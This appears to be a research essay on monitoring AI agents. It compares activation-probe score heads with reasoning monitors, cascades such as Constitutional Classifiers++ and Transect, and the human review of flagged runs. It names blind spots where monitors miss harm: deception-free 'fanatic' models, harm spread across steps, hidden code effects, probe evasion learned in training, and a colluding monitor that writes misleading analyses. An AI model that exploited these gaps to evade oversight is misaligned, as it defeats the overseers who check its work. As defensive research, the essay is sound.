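Activations may not reveal harmful intent if the agent isn't hiding anything. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a deceptive model, the "Liar", with a harmful model that shows no internal sign of deception, the "Fanatic". In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent detected the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in only 21%. The probe also flagged an honest model in 33% of cases, so it missed most Fanatic cases even at a threshold far too loose for real use. If a non-deceptive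 agent's actions are visibly harmful, a monitor that reads the transcript is the better safeguard.

### Why agent-side results may not carry over

A separate monitor's activations are computed from the text it reads, so the limit above applies to every score based on them. An agent's activations also depend on the agent's own weights and on everything it has read, including material missing from the log. They can therefore contain evidence that a score head on the monitor cannot recover.

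Oldfield and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial test. They added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations or subtracted it, while leaving the text unrelated to the choice. A monitor with access to those activations learned to tell the two apart. A separate model that received only the transcript would have had to guess. (Their monitor used a LoRA adapter after the transcript, so it was more powerful than a linear head.)

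In the studies of written reasoning, the head's task was also easier than a monitor-side head's would be. It predicted what a model was about to write from that same model's activations, which serve largely to determine its next output. A separate monitor model's activations reflect what the monitor itself would write next. A monitor reviewing a finished transcript can usually read the agent's answer, so success at forecasting is weak evidence that a head can judge the transcript.

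The loss can still be small when the text contains most of the evidence. It was small in Oldfield and colleagues' main tests, where the same model reread its own runs. A small trusted model would start from different and probably weaker features, so it would need its own test on the kinds of attack in the table below.

| Kind of attack | Evidence the monitor needs | Score head | Reasoning monitor | Strength of support |
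|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spread over harmless-looking steps | How the run develops as a whole | Can work after correction for normal drift, but weaker when few steps carry harm | Probably better if it records links between steps | Measured for agent-side heads, with no direct comparison |
| Action that breaks a distant instruction | The action and the instruction together | Likely to miss it unless the backbone connects the two | Better if it extracts the relevant facts, but length still hurts | Measured for language models, inferred for heads |
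| State that changes step by step | The result of all earlier changes | Likely to miss long chains | Better if it writes out each state, though errors build up | Inferred from theory and small experiments |
| Code or data with a hidden effect | The result of tracing or running it | Likely to miss it when the code looks ordinary | Probably better on short traces | Inferred |
| Policy or attack type absent from training | A written definition or new labelled examples | Often misses attacks or raises false alarms | Better when words can define the harm, worse at predicting a model's habits | Measured, but mostly in separate studies |
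| Behaviour with no trace in the text | A second run or the agent's activations | At chance on a separate model, sometimes successful on the agent | At chance without added evidence | Proved for identical transcripts, measured for agent-side probes on short tasks |

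## What does a human reviewer lose with a bare score, and can a second monitor restore it?

When a monitor flags an agent's run, a person usually has to decide whether the alarm is right. In the billing example, the reviewer has to find the login at step 6, see that the problem is the live database, check that the user ruled it out in step 1, and decide whether to block the agent, undo the change or close the case. A score of 0.83 puts the run in the queue but doesn't help with any of these tasks.

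### A number, a highlight or a reason

With only a score, the reviewer has to read until something looks wrong. An average transcript in Ferrao and Kumar's benchmark has roughly 9,300 words, which takes about 37 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The five minutes per alarm assumed in the first section is realistic only if the reviewer knows where to look. A reviewer who reads everything and finds nothing also can't tell whether the alarm was false or they missed the evidence. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly complains that agent evaluations produce transcripts too large for experts to review consistently.

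A head that scores each token can highlight the tokens that triggered an alarm with almost no extra computation. For a linear probe with mean pooling, the highlights account exactly for the score, because the score is the sum of the tokens' contributions. For a maximum of rolling means, only the highest-scoring window affects the result, so highlighting high-scoring tokens outside it would mislead the reviewer about what triggered the alarm.

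Even an exact highlight can leave out evidence the reviewer needs. A head might mark the login at step 6 because the backbone had connected it to the user's ban, but the ban is an ordinary sentence and would probably stay unmarked. The reviewer would see a login command and have to work out what was wrong with it. Heads can be good at locating harmful passages, as the Iris Cyber Probe was after training on chunk labels, but they don't explain why a passage is harmful.

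Highlights are better suited to machine translation. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses highlighted error spans as one way to explain a system's output, on the grounds that an overall quality score alone is often unreliable or of little use to people. But a translation error is in the phrase itself, whereas the login is wrong because of something the user wrote much earlier.

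A written justification can state the charge and cite both steps.

| The reviewer's task | Score alone | Score with highlighted tokens | Justification that cites steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the passage | Read the whole transcript | Start at the highlight and search for related text | Start at the cited steps |
| Understand the charge | Guess | Infer it from the passage | Read it |
| Check the charge | Nothing specific to check | Judge the passage in context | Compare each claim with its step |
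| Decide | Rely on one's own reading | Rely on one's own reading | Weigh the argument, and perhaps defer to it |

### Do written reasons help people find errors?

Better review tools seem to make people faster, but they can also make them overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants tested a new interface for following the work of computer-using agents. They found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but when they missed an error, they reported more confidence that the agent had been correct, by 0.85 standard deviations. Both estimates are rough because the sample was so small, but they are a reason not to judge a review tool by speed alone.

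In *XAgen* (2025), eight people tried a tool for correcting multi-agent workflows. Three of them praised its language-model judge for quickly pointing out which agent had caused an error. They were praising its convenience, and for a while they might have said the same about a judge that quickly pointed to the wrong agent.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises research on how accurate people are when they work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would do alone. Schmitt and colleagues found that written explanations helped non-experts recognise disinformation, but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. In other studies, contrastive explanations, which argue both for and against a verdict, led people to accept wrong advice less often but also to reject correct advice more often. Workflows that lay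 out several intermediate steps can have the same drawback.

Schemmer and colleagues' method, which *Human-AI Complementarity* recommends, measures these two effects separately. A person first judges a case alone and then sees the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the correct answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the correct answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

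Suppose a reviewer gets 100 alarms, of which 10 are real, and each comes with a written argument that the run was harmful. Without these arguments, the reviewer would recognise 5 of the 10 harmful runs and correctly dismiss 80 of the 90 harmless ones. If relative AI reliance is 80%, the reviewer corrects 4 of the 5 misses after reading the arguments. If relative self-reliance is 90%, the reviewer also reverses 8 of the 80 correct dismissals. Accuracy falls from 85% to 81%, although the reviewer now recognises 9 harmful runs instead of 5.

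That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a safety team. False alarms outnumber real ones, so reviewers who rely even slightly less on their own judgment will wrongly judge many harmless runs to be harmful, but a second review can correct those mistakes. An analysis that wrongly clears a harmful run does more damage because nobody is likely to look at the run again.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that if a persuasive explanation "spoon-feeds" the answer to human raters, they might always follow the AI and so add nothing. The report also mentions an alternative in which people and AI systems label cases separately and a fixed rule combines the labels. The reviewer then can't rely on the AI's argument, but also gets no help finding the evidence.

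### A justification need not be the cause

A written justification can be correct about the transcript without describing how the monitor reached its verdict. The monitor might flag the billing run because it has learned to associate passwords in tool results with harm, and then write a sound paragraph about the user's ban. Na's guardrail models probably did this often, since their verdicts rarely depended on the particular reasoning they wrote.

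When one model explains another's score, the explanation is completely separate from the computation that produced the score. A language model given a flagged transcript and asked to explain the alarm has no access to the score head's weights. It looks for the most suspicious thing in the transcript, which may not be what triggered the alarm.

How much this matters depends on the reader. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent broke a rule can check the user's message and the login. If both are as described, the charge stands, however the monitor reached it. An engineer who wants to know whether the monitor will catch the next case needs to know what actually caused the alarm. If passwords caused it, the monitor will miss an agent that gets into the live database without a password, and a good paragraph about permissions would hide that weakness.

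The reviewer can therefore manage with an unfaithful justification as long as every claim in it leads back to the log.

### Transect's links to the source

In October 2026, AISI released an open-source tool built around such links. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool turns a long agent run into a timeline on which a reviewer can trace any label back to the turns it came from.

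The user first writes a specification for a family of evaluations, which gives the background to the task and defines each kind of behaviour to look for. Structural scanners, which call no language model, then collect facts already in the log, such as messages from a human operator, token counts and the points where software condensed the agent's context. Judged scanners use one or more language models to label the agent's behaviour with the categories in the specification. Transect stores the prompts, inputs and replies behind each label.

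In the paper's example, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper about detecting harmful changes in data. It launched 79 sub-agents, and together they produced almost 13 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all.

Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge. It labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs on either side for context. The timeline shows the most common label and, beneath it, a grey strip that gets darker the more the five labels differ. Its shade shows the share of the ten pairs of labels that differ, so one label that differs from the other four gives 0.4. For research activities, all five labels matched on 81.7% of outputs.

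A pale strip doesn't prove that a label is right, though it's easy to read it that way. Five readings by one model can all contain the same mistake, and in this case the judge was the same model as the agent. Transect can use several different models instead, but they can share mistakes too. Pilditch and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish validity, which would need a comparison with labels from human experts. They also say that the judge's extra text can make a run harder to understand if nobody can verify it.

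The links are most useful for checking labels that are present. Only 2 of the 580 outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the judge may have overlooked them because each output could have only one main label. A reviewer can check the two labelled outputs in minutes, but has to read many of the other 578 to find out what the judge missed. Missed harm is just as hard to find, so a report that links every alleged harm to its source is still weak evidence that the rest of the run was clean.

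Two further practices are worth copying in a monitor: warning reviewers about the limits of the evidence behind a label, and marking unclear cases as unclear. One scanner classifies sub-agents from their instructions, and the paper warns that these may differ from what the sub-agents did. That difference can decide an investigation. Marking a case as unclear is also more useful to a reviewer than a plausible guess. Another scanner examined 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written, to find out why. Fixed rules settled 150 of them, the judge labelled 214, and 558 stayed marked as unclear.

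Transect is a tool for studying evaluations, and the example doesn't test whether reviewers find more misconduct with it. Its format would still suit the billing run. A report could link the user's ban to step 1, the login to step 6 and the misleading summary to step 8, so the reviewer could ignore the prose and read three short passages.

### How a cascade divides the work

Writing such a report for every transcript would bring back most of the cost that a score head saves. A cascade reserves the expensive monitor for cases that the cheap one selects. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. If $s$ is the head's score, the verdict is

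$$f = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the second monitor's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

With $\tau_1 = 0.2$ and $\tau_2 = 0.9$, a score of 0.83 would send the billing run to the second monitor. Moving the thresholds further apart sends the second monitor more cases and raises the cost. The simplest version places the thresholds at equal distances from the head's usual threshold, but Kramár and colleagues get better results by choosing each one separately.

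They tested cascades on the same cyberattack prompts they had used for their pooling rules, with Gemini models as the second monitor. On their weighted measure of error, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04% and the rolling-attention probe alone scored 2.64%. A cascade that sent 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

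Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The 8% and the fiftieth may come from different threshold settings, or the cascade may send mostly short prompts to Flash.

Although the language model, Flash, is the better monitor, sending it more cases past a certain point raised the error again. Flash makes mistakes on some cases that the probe scores confidently and correctly, and the cascade avoids those mistakes by keeping the probe's score.

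The improvement over Flash is uncertain, because the error bars are wide and most overlap. The plotted results also come from trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make a cascade look better than it is, although Kramár and colleagues think the effect is unimportant because they varied only one parameter. The large cost saving doesn't depend on this small difference in accuracy.

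Under this rule, cases above $\tau_2$ skip the second monitor, so a human reviewer would see only a score for the most suspicious runs. That makes sense for a system that blocks prompts automatically. If a person has to review the alarm, the operator should drop the upper threshold and have the second monitor write an analysis of every case above $\tau_1$.

### Two monitors that make different mistakes

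Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows more directly why a probe and a language model can work well together. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two fine-tuned language models, a small one that read all the traffic and one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that read about 10% of it. The small model cost a third as much per exchange, but because it read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe on the main model's activations removed nearly all of the small model's cost.

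They also compared how three monitors ranked roughly 7,000 attempts to extract information about weapons. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two language models did, even though all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two language models, and cost less. The probe reads the internal state of the model under attack, while the other two read text, so they probably pick up partly different evidence. (Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.)

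In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. For these, the system adds the two scores before applying the logistic function:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

So a high enough probe score can outweigh a classifier that detects nothing wrong, whereas in the Gemini cascade Flash's verdict replaces the probe's.

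Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. The first stage could therefore have a false alarm rate that would be too high if each alarm blocked a user or went to a person. The system also used about a fortieth of the computation of a single language-model classifier that reads every exchange.

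Human attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the previous generation of classifiers. One discovery is too few to measure a rate, since a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand would also be consistent with it. The gain in robustness is therefore much less well established than the savings.

The second stage of this system returns another score, which is enough to refuse a request but leaves a reviewer with two numbers and no explanation of the alarm. Both cascades also target users who misuse a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that neither addresses a misaligned model, such as one that has learned to evade a probe during reinforcement learning.

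### What the first stage throws away

However good the second monitor is, it can't catch a run that it never receives. Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful runs that the head passes on and $r_2$ the share of those that the second monitor catches. The recall of the cascade is

$$R = r_1 r_2$$

If the head sends 80% of harmful runs to the second monitor, and the second monitor catches 90% of those, their combined recall is 72%. A perfect second monitor would raise it only to 80%.

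An operator can also have the second monitor read a random 5% of the runs that the head didn't pass on. The full set of these runs contains 20% of the harmful ones, so the sample adds $0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.009$, or 0.9 percentage points, to recall. To raise recall from 72% to 80% this way, the second monitor would have to read 44% of the remaining runs.

The random sample looks even worse as a way of catching harm when we count the transcripts it adds. Take the million transcripts from the first section, 100 of them harmful, and suppose the head also passes on 5% of the harmless ones. The second monitor then receives about 50,000 transcripts. If it flags 1% of the harmless ones, human reviewers get about 572 alarms, 72 of them real. The random sample adds another 47,500 transcripts, which nearly doubles the second monitor's work, and catches an average of 0.9 more harmful runs.

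The operator would usually gain more by lowering the head's threshold, as long as harmful runs below it still tend to score higher than harmless ones. A random sample can still reveal attacks that the head can't detect, such as a long chain of changes in state, because it doesn't depend on the head's ranking. But this is slow. In this example, the head has missed 20 harmful runs, and there is about a 40% chance that the second monitor finds none of them in the sample. An operator who wants to measure the misses sooner can plant test attacks in the traffic, provided they resemble real ones.

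In a cascade where both monitors have to flag a run, differences between their mistakes lower recall and help only by removing false alarms. Suppose that, reading everything, the head would catch 80% of harmful runs and the second monitor 90%. The cascade's recall can then be anything from 70%, if they never miss the same run, to 80%, if the second monitor catches every run that the head catches. To catch runs that one of the monitors misses, the operator has to combine their scores or raise an alarm when either one fires, which means running both on everything. Anthropic's system combines the scores, but only for exchanges that the probe has escalated.

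The same calculation applies to longer chains. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents. Transcripts pass through activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent and an automated investigation before people respond. If each of these four automated layers received only what the previous one passed on and caught 90% of the harmful runs it received, 66% of harmful runs would reach a person.

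The order fits the reviewer's needs well. A probe can screen a large volume of transcripts, a model that reads a transcript can describe the suspected misconduct, and an investigating agent could in principle obtain evidence that the transcript lacks, for example by repeating the run with different data. But each added layer can also dismiss a real case, so the operator needs to sample the dismissals from every layer, not only those from the probes.

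### One frozen model in both roles

The strongest model available is the obvious second monitor, but using it raises the trust problem again, because a strong model that shares the agent's preferences could write a fluent analysis that clears the agent. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that companies often build monitors from their own internal models, and argues that independent evaluators should test the trustworthiness of these monitors separately from their capability.

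One design avoids adding an untrusted model. A small trusted model with frozen weights reads every transcript, and a score head computes a score from its activations. If the score passes the threshold, the operator appends an instruction to the transcript, asking the same model to write an analysis for the reviewer that cites the steps involved.

The design adds fairly little time. The instruction comes at the end, so the model can reuse the computation it has already done. Ferrao and Kumar found that writing a rationale makes a transcript take ten times as long. At that rate, if the head flags 5% of transcripts and the model writes rationales only for those, the total time is about $1 + 0.05 \times 9 = 1.45$ times that of a single pass over everything, compared with 10 times for writing about every transcript.

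A written analysis of each flagged run gives the reviewer a specific accusation to check and a place to start. Writing it also lets the model work through chains of steps that a single pass might miss. The developer's earlier tests of the frozen model still hold for a single pass, but not for the many passes the model runs while writing. The developer should therefore also test the model as it writes, including whether it ever writes misleading analyses on purpose.

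Runs that score below the threshold are still missed, as in any cascade. The analysis also can't show what caused the score. Although the analysis and the score come from the same activations, the model's output layer and the score head apply different weights to them and are not connected to each other.

The score head and the second monitor may well disagree. Wiryadi's probes on vulnerable code outperformed the written reasoning of the same models, so a model may fail to explain an alarm that its own activations support. If the operator closes every case in which the second monitor finds nothing wrong, the operator will discard some of the head's best catches. If the operator sends those cases on anyway, the reviewer again has only a score and some highlights.

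Pointing the model to the highlighted passage would help it find the evidence, but would also encourage it to make an unfounded accusation. It would be safer to also ask the model for the best innocent explanation and let it answer that there is no evidence of harm.

Using one backbone for both roles also makes the second opinion less independent. The disagreements between Anthropic's probe and classifier were useful, but the two were built on different models. If the small model missed the link between the login and the ban on its first pass, its written analysis may miss it too. A second trusted model from another family would probably provide a better check, but it would require another pass over each flagged transcript.

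The reviewer may also give the first score too much weight. Someone who knows that a run scored 0.97 will expect to find harm, and a fluent analysis will seem to confirm it. The two monitors can appear to have reached the same conclusion independently, when the second was only told to explain the first one's score. Anthropic's formula at least fixes the probe's weight at 55%, whereas no one sets how much weight a reviewer gives the score.

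The operator can hide the score from both the model and the reviewer until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Mixing some randomly chosen unflagged runs into the queue would stop the reviewer from assuming that every case is suspicious. To test this, the operator can add runs whose correct verdict is known, pair some of them with a convincing but wrong analysis, and measure how often reviewers keep a correct judgement after reading that analysis.
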